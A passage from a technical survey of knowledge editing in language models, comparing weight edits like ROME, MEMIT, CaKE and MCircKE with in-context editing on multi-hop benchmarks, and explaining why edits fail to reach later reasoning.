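*In-context editing*, the baseline for comparison with the weight edits, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, which starts with "Imagine that", states the fact, and then asks the test question. This baseline beat ROME by more than 10 points on average in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. For popular subjects in LLaMA, it scored 57.2% on logical generalization and 78.0% on relation specificity, against 22.0% and 20.6% for ROME. But on recent facts in GPT-NeoX, it scored 29.0% on Compositionality I, against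 54.3% for ROME. GPT-3 scored very high on most criteria, but only 31% to 33% on logical generalization in two of the three subsets, partly because it often declined to answer.

In-context editing does not change the stored fact, so its success shows that a change can spread widely without an edit to the lookup stage. However, the change lasts only while the fact is in the prompt, and Slocum and colleagues found that prompted beliefs give way easily when challenged.

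Larger models handled ROME edits better, across sizes from 345 million to 20 billion parameters. This trend may partly come from how Cohen and colleagues filtered the questions. On recent facts, 29% of the questions passed the filter for GPT-2 XL and 45% for GPT-NeoX, so the models answered different sets of questions. Size mattered less with in-context editing, where LLaMA 7B was competitive with the much larger GPT-3.

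The subject's popularity made a larger difference. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. SDF had similar trouble with basic facts about the world. But models were better at keeping a popular subject's existing facts, which the preservation criterion tests.

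### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on *multi-hop* questions, which require combining several facts. One such question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The correct answer is now Beijing, but to reach it the model must combine both edits with a fact it had already learned, that Watt worked for the university.

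The benchmark contains 9,218 cases of this kind, with chains of two to four facts, and Zhong and colleagues tested a sample of 3,000. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact. Each question had three wordings, and a model got credit if it answered any one of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results in per cent.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop, step by step |
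|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Even before editing, the model could not combine most of the facts it knew, so the fair baseline is its original score of 40.5%. After MEMIT, it answered only 7.0% of the questions, although it could recall every link in 91.3% of the chains.

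Asking the model to reason step by step helped ROME most, but ROME's score still reached only about half that of the unedited model. It helped MEND more on a separate set of 1,868 questions about real changes, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. MEND's score on these rose from 16.0% to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model on the original questions. The model can apparently use an edited fact more easily once it has written the fact down. Most current models reason before they answer, so tests that forbid this may underestimate how well an edit works in practice.

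Zhong and colleagues extended the idea with MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences in an external memory. The model splits the question into steps, drafts an answer to each, and checks it against the most relevant stored edit. MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J and 52.1% with GPT-3.5, but the GPT-3.5 score fell to 30.9% when the memory held the edits for all 3,000 cases.

That last figure needs some caution because *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 cases had wrong reference answers when all the edits were active together. An edit made for one question had altered the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the sample in September 2024. The scores in the table should not be affected, since they come from applying one case's edits at a time.

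### Where the tests stood by late 2026

Newer models and methods score far higher on MQuAKE, but the average combines two importantly different kinds of question. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, separates questions whose answer is the newly written object from questions in which that object is only a *bridge* to the answer. Suppose an edit makes a novelist a citizen of Japan. If you ask for the citizenship of the person who wrote one of her novels, the answer is "Japan". If you ask who the head of state of her country is, the model has to get from Japan to a fact that wasn't part of the edit. In RippleEdits, Compositionality II contains the first kind of question and Compositionality I the second.

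Shi edited Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning them on each fact and six paraphrases, then tested them without step-by-step reasoning. When the answer was the new object, the models got 81% to 89% right. On 213 bridge questions, they got about 30% right, compared with 51% to 54% for the unedited models on the original versions of those questions. Bridge questions are a minority of the standard test. For Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 two-hop cases end in the new object, so plain fine-tuning can score 71% overall despite low accuracy on bridge questions.

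In 25% to 56% of their errors on bridge questions, the models answered with the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. Wang and Reid saw the same mistake in Mamba models. CaKE, which adds practice questions about reasoning with each new fact, did no better than plain fine-tuning on bridge questions. Shi's own method, which trains the model to represent the new object within a question as it does when reading about that object, did much better, at 62% to 71%. It also did less damage, with Qwen2.5 keeping 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning.

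*COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) makes the questions harder in a different way. Its 11,924 questions involve relations with several objects, and many require finding the objects that two lists share. For example, the original answer to the question of where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed is Los Angeles. After an edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*, the right answer is Los Angeles and San Francisco. The benchmark scores the added city and the retained one separately, then averages the two scores.

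Cheng and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, MeLLo and PokeMQA, a memory-based method similar to MeLLo, on five models. The best result was 47.1%, for MeLLo with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scoring retained and new answers separately is useful because the two scores can differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B edited with MEMIT kept 33.2% of the answers that should have stayed the same but gave only 4.9% of the new ones. Weight edits could also score much lower when there were many of them. MEMIT's score on Qwen2.5-7B was 28.6% for one case at a time, 24.5% for 100 and 2.0% for 3,000.

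The weight edits did surprisingly well on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, where MEMIT scored 22.4% and MeLLo 3.8%. But when Cheng and colleagues looked at individual answers, they found that the edited model repeated the new fact in response to any related question, whether or not it fitted, which inflated the score for added answers. Unwanted spread can therefore look like wanted spread if the test has too few questions to which the new fact is the wrong answer.

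*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found a gap between stating a new fact and reasoning with it, for both weight edits and in-context edits. The gap was wider in smaller models.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures both wanted and unwanted changes to related facts for the same edits. The *positive ripple rate* is the share of facts that should change for which the edited model gives the new answer. The *negative ripple rate* is the share of facts that should stay the same that the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. Across five methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.5% and the negative rate 64.7%. AlphaEdit had a higher positive rate than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also a higher negative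 rate (71.2% against 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to update related facts, had the highest positive rate and the lowest negative rate, so a method can produce more of the wanted changes without producing more of the unwanted ones.

Huang and colleagues then built a method that plans the wanted changes and the protected facts together. On RippleEdits with Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 60.5% and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. But in this comparison every method received related facts to edit along with the original request. The scores therefore measure how well a method can edit in consequences it has been given, rather than how well a change spreads unaided. They are not comparable with the 2023 results.

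### Which beliefs ought to change?

All these tests assume that someone knows the right answers after the edit, but an edit request doesn't always determine them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing a model's knowledge is a form of belief revision, a problem philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on a solution.

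One of their examples is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both men could now be American, Canadian, or from the same third country, so it is unclear what the model should say about Obama's nationality.

To see how little the request settles, leave out third countries and suppose that, before the edit, the model gives a small probability a to Obama being Canadian and a small probability b to Trudeau being American. If the two are independent, then after learning that the men are compatriots, the model should believe that both are American with probability

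P = (1 − a)b / [(1 − a)b + a(1 − b)]

If a is 0.001 and b is 0.003, P is about 0.75, and the model should go on calling Obama American. If the values are swapped, P is about 0.25, and it should call him Canadian. The right answer depends on which of two very unlikely things the model assigned the lower probability, and no benchmark measures that before scoring an edit. A test writer who has to choose one answer would be guessing whether Obama's nationality should change.

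Even the Prince example involves a choice of this kind. Full brothers share a mother, so either Carminowe's mother or Prince's has to change, unless the two are only half-brothers. RippleEdits treats Prince's mother as fixed, which is a sensible convention but doesn't follow from the edit.

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems, and some remain even when the edit is clear. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, that should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. An edit also comes without a source or conversational context, so the model has no information about how strong the evidence is. And if language models imitate many authors instead of having one set of beliefs, it is unclear whose belief the edit is supposed to change.

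Hase and colleagues' answer was to build a small world in which the right response can be calculated. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about entities from Wikidata, with dependencies they had chosen themselves. Where someone studied, for instance, affects what job they are likely to have. They call the first property upstream and the second downstream, in the sense of one fact making another more likely. They trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this text, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to work out what the transformer should believe after each edit:

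p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | person)

The sum is over all schools. Editing the school changes the last term, which changes the probability of each job. In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician.

The transformer learned the new school but not the new occupation. In cases where the edit should have changed the most likely downstream answer, the model always gave the right school afterwards, but its accuracy on the downstream fact fell from 97% to 1%. However, this result comes from only one editing method, a rank-1 LoRA update, on a very small model. The training text also stated people's occupations outright, so the model may have memorised them without learning that they depend on education, in which case no edit to the school could have changed the occupation.

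Documents can remove some of the ambiguity before training starts. The universe contexts that Slocum and colleagues wrote for SDF describe a world in some detail, so they specify many consequences that a single sentence would leave open, though someone still has to decide what that world is like.

### Behaviour without a list of consequences

A database like Wikidata gives rough guidance on which other facts should change when one fact is edited, but edits to behaviour have no such guide. Suppose a developer weakens a model's tendency to see writers as easily hurt. No rule like "siblings have the same mother" settles whether the model should also become blunter about a business plan or a child's drawing. The edit's actual effects depend on which behaviours use that concept inside the model, and a developer can't work that out from a description of the concept.

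The factual tests support two cautions about behavioural edits. Success on the prompts used to make an edit is weak evidence of how far it will spread, and measuring wanted spread without also measuring damage is misleading. But an edit to flattery may generalize even though an edit to someone's citizenship did not. A multi-hop question requires the model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another, whereas a model that represents a writer as easily hurt may soften its criticism without a second lookup.

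One way to proceed without a list is to measure where the changes went, and judge them afterwards. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, do this for unlearning. They define the ripple effect at distance x from the target as

R(x) = average of [U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)] over concepts c at distance x

where U is accuracy on questions about a concept, θ is the original model and θ′ the edited one. The result is a curve instead of a single score. For distance, they used how similar the text of two Wikipedia articles is, according to an embedding model. They then tested eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, with about 353,000 questions.

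Every method reduced accuracy most near the target and less further away, though some caused large losses at every distance. Accuracy also fell much less on questions about closely related topics than on the benchmark questions the methods were meant to make the model fail. The methods had partly removed the answers to the benchmark questions instead of the knowledge behind them.

A similar curve for flattery would need a different measure of distance. Praise for a bad essay and agreement with a false medical claim have few words in common, but in the toy model they had the same upstream cause. If distance were measured by wording, a successful upstream edit could look like damage to something unrelated. Rinberg and colleagues say they don't prescribe what a good curve looks like, because a flat line that is acceptable in one application could be disastrous in another.

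The developer can still list the changes they expect, but the list will reflect their own decisions rather than what the edit logically entails. Before the edit, they might decide that the model should agree less with false claims but stay as gentle towards someone in mourning, and they might leave feedback on a beginner's first poem undecided. They could then score the first two as RippleEdits does, and report what happened to the third without scoring it. Another developer with a different list might judge the same edit a failure.

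## Why an edit does or does not reach later reasoning

Suppose an edit makes a model say that the American baseball player Eddie Mathews was a British citizen. If you then ask for the capital of the country he was a citizen of, the model may still answer "Washington D.C." In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain failures like this by the depth at which a model looks up each fact. The model can look up the same fact in an early layer for one question and in a later layer for another, so an edit at a single depth will miss some of these lookups.

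### The two-hop circuit

The question about the capital takes two hops, from Mathews to a country and from that country to its capital. The country is the bridge, and the question never names it. In symbols, the model has to compute

answer = F₂(F₁(Mathews, citizenship), capital)

where F₁ and F₂ are lookups. According to Yao and colleagues, early layers find the bridge at the last token of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of". The middle layers carry it to the last token of the whole prompt, along with the relation "capital". Later layers then look up the capital there.

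To test whether the last token holds both the bridge entity and the relation, researchers replaced its representation of each. On a prompt asking for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the bridge entity, France, with China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Swaps of this kind worked 85% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the relation "official currency" with "capital", which should change the answer to Paris, worked only about 55% of the time in both models. The evidence that the last token holds the bridge entity is therefore stronger than the evidence that it holds the relation.

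Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found the same order in GPT-J. Using the logit lens on the last token, they saw the bridge peak in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the country outright, its name did not peak before the answer. Suppressing the bridge at the last token lowered the probability of the right answer, mostly when done in layers 17 to 19.

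They concluded that MLPs in about layers 17 to 21 look up the second fact. The evidence for this step is weaker, because they read the answer off the same MLP output that they had altered, with no further computation in between. If they are right, ROME and MEMIT don't edit the MLPs that look up the second fact, because both methods change much earlier layers.

Unedited models often fail at two-hop questions too, even when they know both facts. For questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, Yao and colleagues could detect the bridge at the last token in 68% of cases, on average from about layer 13 of 32. For facts that the model knew but could not use as the second hop of any question, they detected it there in only 18% of cases, and not until about layer 21, which leaves few layers for the second lookup. Copying the bridge from the earlier token to the last one often fixed the answer.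 An edit can therefore work as intended and still fail to reach later reasoning, because the model was already bad at passing that kind of information along.

A model can also skip the intermediate step. If it associates the Eiffel Tower directly with Paris, it can name the capital of the tower's country without first working out the country, so an edit that moves the tower to another country may not change the answer.

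### Early and late edits miss different questions

Yao and colleagues describe early and late edits with one formula. For an MLP with input x,

output = Wx + G(x) · δ(x)

where Wx is the original output and δ(x) is the change. G(x) is a gate that equals 1 if x matches the representation that the edit was made for, and 0 otherwise. ROME has no literal gate, but it shapes its update so that other inputs barely trigger it.

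Suppose you edit an early layer to change Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The question "What is the capital of Spain?" contains the word "Spain", so the edited layer receives the input that triggers the edit. If you instead ask for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship, the model identifies the country as Spain only after the edited layer. The edit isn't triggered, so the later layers retrieve Madrid.

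An edit can also come too late. If you change Mathews's citizenship in one of the last layers, the model may already have used "United States" to look up the capital.

To check this, Yao and colleagues compared ROME, applied at layer 5, with WISE. WISE adds a second copy of some MLP weights in a late layer and switches to that copy when the input resembles an edited fact. The table shows percentage accuracy on multi-hop questions.

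| Method | Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (early) | Llama-3-8B | 16.7 | 7.8 |
| ROME (early) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| WISE (late) | Llama-3-8B | 49.9 | 67.4 |
| WISE (late) | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 33.6 |

All four rows fit the prediction, although the gap for ROME on Qwen is small. ROME also does badly when the edited fact comes first, so depth can't be its only problem.

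Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap for PMET, another locate-then-edit method that changes early MLPs. After the edit, GPT-J's score on two-hop questions rose from 50.6% to 64.3% when the edited fact came first, but fell from 41.7% to 2.9% when it came second.

The results in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) mostly fit this pattern. On LLaMA2-7B, the paper compares ROME, applied at layer 5, with its own method, MEGA, which steers layers 13 to 31. On two-hop questions from RippleEdits, ROME scored 20% when the edited fact came first and 4% when it came second, while MEGA scored 7% and 25%. SAKE, which steers only the last layer, is an exception. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 60% when the edited fact came first, the best result of any method, and 35% when it came second. These figures come from only 73 edits of each kind.

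The two-hop circuit also helps explain why edited models do better when they reason step by step. Once the model has written "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", "Spain" is in the text, and the next step is an ordinary question about Spain's capital, which an edit to early layers can reach. How much this helps depends on how well the model reasons. With PMET on GPT-J, a step-by-step prompt raised accuracy on MQuAKE only from 6.5% to 11.9% for questions in which the edited facts came late in the chain.

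### Editing along the whole path

If a model retrieves the same fact at two depths, the obvious fix is to edit both. Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, first edits the early MLPs with a direct prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper MLPs with a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

They also tried changing only the prompt or only the depth of this second edit. The table shows multi-hop accuracy for GPT-J on part of MQuAKE.

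| Second edit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (PMET alone) | 15.9 |
| Direct prompt, deeper layers | 17.7 |
| Two-hop prompt, early layers | 15.1 |
| Two-hop prompt, deeper layers (IFMET) | 28.4 |

This experiment varies both the place edited and the training target, so it comes close to the test missing from the dispute over which matters more. Neither change helped much alone. The edit had to be made in the deeper layers, using a prompt in which the model inferred Spain.

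On MQuAKE questions with the edited facts late in the chain, IFMET raised accuracy from 6.5% to 33.4%. The model gave its old answer on 24.3% of these questions, down from 41.9%. But Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from the benchmark's own facts, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar chains.

Yao and colleagues' method, CaKE, uses LoRA to train the MLPs in every layer on tasks that require the edited fact at different points in the computation. Suppose the edit makes a fictional PersonX a citizen of Japan. In one task, PersonX wears green, two other people wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can recall the country, which pushes the recall into later layers. In another task, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions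 PersonX's country. Here, it has to recall the country early enough to use it to find the page.

The table shows results on MQuAKE. "Single hops" is accuracy on the individual steps, and plain LoRA trains on the new fact without the extra tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of IFMET because its code was not public.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, single hops | Llama-3-8B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5-7B, single hops | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop |
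|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 75.4 | 10.7 |
| IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 | 83.7 | 25.7 |
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 24.9 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 90.6 | 61.4 |

CaKE's practice tasks do seem to help an edit spread, but by less than the results for the smaller models suggest. In those models, CaKE's data appeared to more than double the spread of an edit compared with plain LoRA. Plain LoRA also taught them the individual facts much less reliably, so some of CaKE's advantage must come from learning the facts at all. On Llama-3-70B, where both methods got about 93% of the single hops right, CaKE had a smaller lead on multi-hop questions, with 65.4% correct against 53.2% for plain LoRA. In Shi's later tests, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning when the new object was only a bridge to the answer.

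Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, took the opposite approach. Their method, MCircKE, keeps the training data simple and restricts where the model can change. It turns the original facts into a two-hop prompt and makes a second version about a different subject. One prompt might ask for the head of state of the footballer Fernando Santos's country, and the other for that of Lionel Messi's. It then scores each connection e between two components as

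φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average gradient

where x_clean and x_corrupt are the signals on that connection for the two prompts. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the signal, and MCircKE averages it over several blends of the two prompts. It keeps the few thousand connections with the largest scores and trains only the components they join.

On GPT-2 Large, MCircKE scored 50.4% on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, compared with 24.1% for plain LoRA and 35.0% for CaKE. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3%, plain LoRA 9.8% and CaKE 56.3%. Adding CaKE's practice tasks to MCircKE lowered its multi-hop score on GPT-2 Large slightly, to 47.3%, but raised recall of the edited fact from 64.9% to 73.2%.

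These results are only limited evidence that an edit's location mostly determines whether it reaches later reasoning, because MCircKE chooses which components to edit using a two-hop prompt built from the same chain of facts as the test question. The choice therefore already contains information about that question. Developers correcting flattery wouldn't have that advantage, because they want the edit to reach situations they haven't thought of.

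### Predicting spread from gradients

Two facts may be closely related in the world but stored in different weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a measure of how far two facts share weights. For a fact x with question qₓ and answer aₓ, and a related fact y with question q_y and answer a_y,

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

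Each gradient ∇P lists how much an answer's probability would change if you nudged each weight. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A short calculation shows why this might predict spread. Write gₓ and g_y for the two gradients, and suppose that training lowers the probability of the old answer aₓ by moving the weights a small step, −ηgₓ. To a first approximation, the probability of the related old answer then changes by

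ΔP(a_y | q_y) ≈ −η gₓ · g_y = −η ‖gₓ‖ ‖g_y‖ · GradSim(x, y)

Suppose the edit changes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian. If GradSim is high, weakening "United States" also weakens "English" as DiCaprio's language, but if it is near zero, "English" stays as it was. Nothing in the formula makes "Arabic" more likely, so GradSim is a better predictor of whether the edit will disturb a related answer than of whether the new related answer will be right.

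Qin and colleagues computed GradSim for facts in RippleEdits and edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT. GradSim had strong positive correlations, as high as 0.85, with the spread of an edit on the four criteria for wanted changes. It did not correlate significantly with spread on the two criteria for facts that should stay the same. The data points fell into two clusters, probably because some edits had succeeded and others had failed, so part of the correlation may reflect whether an edit worked at all. Qin and colleagues also stress that they have not shown that gradient similarity causes the spread.

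Their three case studies show why logical relations are a poor guide to how an edit will spread:

- **Negation.** After the edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original sentence and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit changed both.
- **Repeating the new answer.** Asked about DiCaprio's language, edited models often said "Syria". The gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the gradient of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
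- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the similarity between a fact in one language and the same fact in the other was mostly near zero, and edits rarely carried over.

The paper's abstract links all three failures to low similarity, but similarity was high for negation. The cases fit the simpler rule that an edit spreads to whatever shares its weights, whether or not it should. A developer could compute GradSim before an edit to get some warning that it will miss related questions it should reach or affect ones it shouldn't, but only for questions they had already thought to check.

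### Edits that drown out the old fact

The two-hop circuit explains why an edit might never reach the computation it should change. An edit could also fail to affect later reasoning because the old fact is still in the model. Nanda suspected this, describing ROME as adding louder facts that drown out the old ones. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea in *One Mask to Rule Them All*.

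They made thousands of separate edits to CounterFact facts with ROME and MEMIT. Then they looked for a single set of weights that they could switch off to undo all of them. If Ŵ is an edited weight matrix, the repaired version is

Ŵ ⊙ K

where K is a grid of ones and zeros of the same size, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A zero deletes that weight. Holmov and colleagues trained one K on 3,000 edits, rewarding it for making the original answer more likely than the new one. They also penalised it for deleting too many weights or changing the model's other predictions. Then they tried it on up to 1,700 edits that had played no part in training.

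| Method | Model | Weights deleted | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

The mask had no information about the unseen facts, so it could not have supplied the old answers, which must have survived the edit. "Reversed" only means that the old answer became more likely than the new one, but for 60% to 78% of the unseen edits, the repaired model's top prediction also matched the original model's.

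Holmov and colleagues think the edits work through "overattention", in which the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal and attention in later layers picks it up at the expense of the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the signal for the answer at the edited layer 35 times as strong. Attention in later layers then pushed much harder towards the new answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as they did for the original fact. Applying the mask during editing removed the extra push from attention, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

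The evidence for a strong signal is good, but the evidence for overattention is weaker. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers pushed towards each answer. That push could grow because attention heads attend to the subject more, or because they copy a stronger signal from it without attending to it more. A mask that deletes weights at the edited layer would reduce the push in either case. Since 38% of edits still succeeded with the mask in place, the deleted weights are important but not necessary for every edit.

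Cao and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP contributed to an answer before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. This was true of ROME and MEMIT, but also of fine-tuning and in-context editing, which doesn't change the weights. These models may use late attention to extract any answer, as Geva and colleagues found for unedited facts. Cao and colleagues also found that MLPs help attention suppress the old fact, which doesn't fit well with the claim that an edit barely changes what later MLPs do.

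*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* reports that late attention can restore the old answer as well. Its main test puts extra text before the sentence the model has to complete. For example, after an edit that changes the president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the prompt might first ask whether Biden is the president. Other prompts began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer or with the old answer repeated. On Llama-3-8B, ROME passed every direct test, but the model went back to its old answer in 38% to 62% of cases when the extra text was added. For AlphaEdit, the range was 35% to 73%. The dataset contains only cases selected for showing this problem, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary edits fail.

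In the early layers, the extra text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did not make the old answer prominent there. Attention in later layers then brought in the old answer. The paper traces this effect to particular attention heads whose weights encode the original fact. But all three kinds of extra text contain the old answer, so some heads may just be copying it from the prompt.

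These studies are compatible if late attention passes on whichever answer has the stronger signal. After an ordinary question, the new answer has the stronger signal, but a hint can make the old answer's signal stronger again. The strength of the new answer's signal might also explain why edited models repeat the new object when asked for something else, such as answering "Syria" when asked for DiCaprio's language. But old facts that survive an edit can't explain every failure, because most of the wrong answers that Cohen and colleagues saw after ROME edits were not the old ones.

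Later layers can also compensate for a change upstream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023), cited by Holmov and colleagues, found that disabling one layer of a language model causes later layers to increase their contributions and partly restore the original output. Removing an upstream concept may therefore change behaviour less than the concept's normal role would suggest. Similarly, the shift towards happiness in *Stories in Space* faded after a few layers.

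Compensation by later layers may be one reason why edits have to be strong. If later layers can supply the old fact by other routes, deleting it from one layer may do little, while adding a much stronger competing signal can override it. But that signal may also override other facts where it shouldn't. If a developer steers against an upstream concept and sees no effect, the concept may still matter. To find out, they would have to check whether the change was still present several layers later, or repeat the intervention across a range of layers.

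### Models designed to let edits spread

The failures so far come from models that retrieve the same fact from more than one place. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* tests models that must retrieve from the same place repeatedly. It trains small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities and two-hop questions about them. Some models have a shared memory, a set of 128 small MLPs that the model uses three times while processing a question. Some are also looped, meaning they run the same three layers four times instead of having twelve different layers.

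In the looped models with a memory, every fact tested had one main location, which the model used both to answer direct questions and for the second hop of two-hop questions. The study then edited facts that served as the first hop. The table shows how often a successful edit also produced the right new answer to a two-hop question, averaged over five training runs.

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
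|---|---|---|
| Twelve different layers | 1.4% | 81.0% |
| Three layers, looped | 12.9% | 86.3% |

Every run with a memory did better than every run without one. Looping made much less difference, so running the same computation again isn't enough to make an edit spread.

The result for the ordinary twelve-layer model is less informative than it looks. This model could not answer two-hop questions about combinations it hadn't seen in training, so it had probably memorised the answers it got right. If so, no edit to a single fact could have changed them. The looped model without a memory is a better comparison because it did learn to combine facts. Edits to it still spread poorly, but the location of each fact was searched for much more thoroughly in the looped models with a memory than in those without one, so a better choice of weights to edit might have narrowed the gap.

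The shared location also holds some unrelated facts, which an edit can alter. Changing a single row of weights in the memory altered about 0.1% of randomly chosen facts, but 6% to 30% of the facts stored in the same small MLP. Changing all 320 rows altered 78% to 92% of the facts in that MLP, without making the edit spread any better. Edits still spread 78% of the time when the memory had only 13 larger MLPs, so they can spread without storing each fact almost separately.

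A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "smoker" or "cough", and then uses them to predict the final answer. In the standard design, every concept feeds directly into the answer and none affects any other, so if a doctor corrects "smoker", the model's prediction for the concept "bronchitis" stays the same. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) instead builds the dependencies between concepts into the model. Its models classify images and simple records and don't generate text.

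De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts in a causal graph and compute each one from its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of a concept, the sum runs over its causes Vⱼ, and θᵢⱼ is the weight that a separate network gives each cause for each input. If you correct one concept, the model recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph. Across the datasets tested, these models gained more accuracy on downstream concepts than the alternatives did, with fewer corrections, and were about as accurate without any corrections.

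The graph also lets a developer block an unwanted influence. De Felice and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, using an invented hiring rule in which looking attractive made someone count as "qualified" and being qualified led to a job. When they set the value of "qualified" by hand, attractiveness no longer affected hiring in their model. In three models without a causal graph, it still changed the hiring prediction by 12% to 22%, because attractiveness also fed directly into the prediction in those models.

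An upstream correction spreads in these models because the graph contains every route from one concept to another. Ordinary language models don't come with such a graph, and drawing one is hard even for a small domain. De Felice and colleagues combined a standard algorithm with a language model's judgements to recover known graphs from data. For a network of car insurance variables with 52 true connections, the result still contained 18 errors. Wrong or missing connections would make a correction change concepts it shouldn't or fail to reach ones it should.

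## How side effects change with the depth of the edit

In the toy model, the upstream edit removed the model's gentleness, while the edit near the output did no harm. If a layer's depth were a good guide to its place in the causal graph, early edits should do the most damage and late edits the least.

Researchers can check this with unlearning, by applying one method at several layers and measuring both what the model forgets and what else it loses. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) made this comparison in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* while working on the problem that knowledge a model has forgotten in one language often survives in others. When they trained all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B to forget chemistry using only Hindi questions, accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi but stayed the same in the other six languages. When they used only English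 questions, accuracy fell from 86% to 28% in English, but no lower than 43% in any other language. They suspected that the depth of the edit was responsible.

### How RMU works

Their main method was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the activations that a model forms when it reads unwanted material. The developer supplies a *forget set* of text on the unwanted subject and a *retain set* of other text. RMU picks a random direction u and keeps it fixed. As Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write it, training then minimises

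L = L_forget + αL_retain

L_forget = average of Σ ‖h(t) − cu‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

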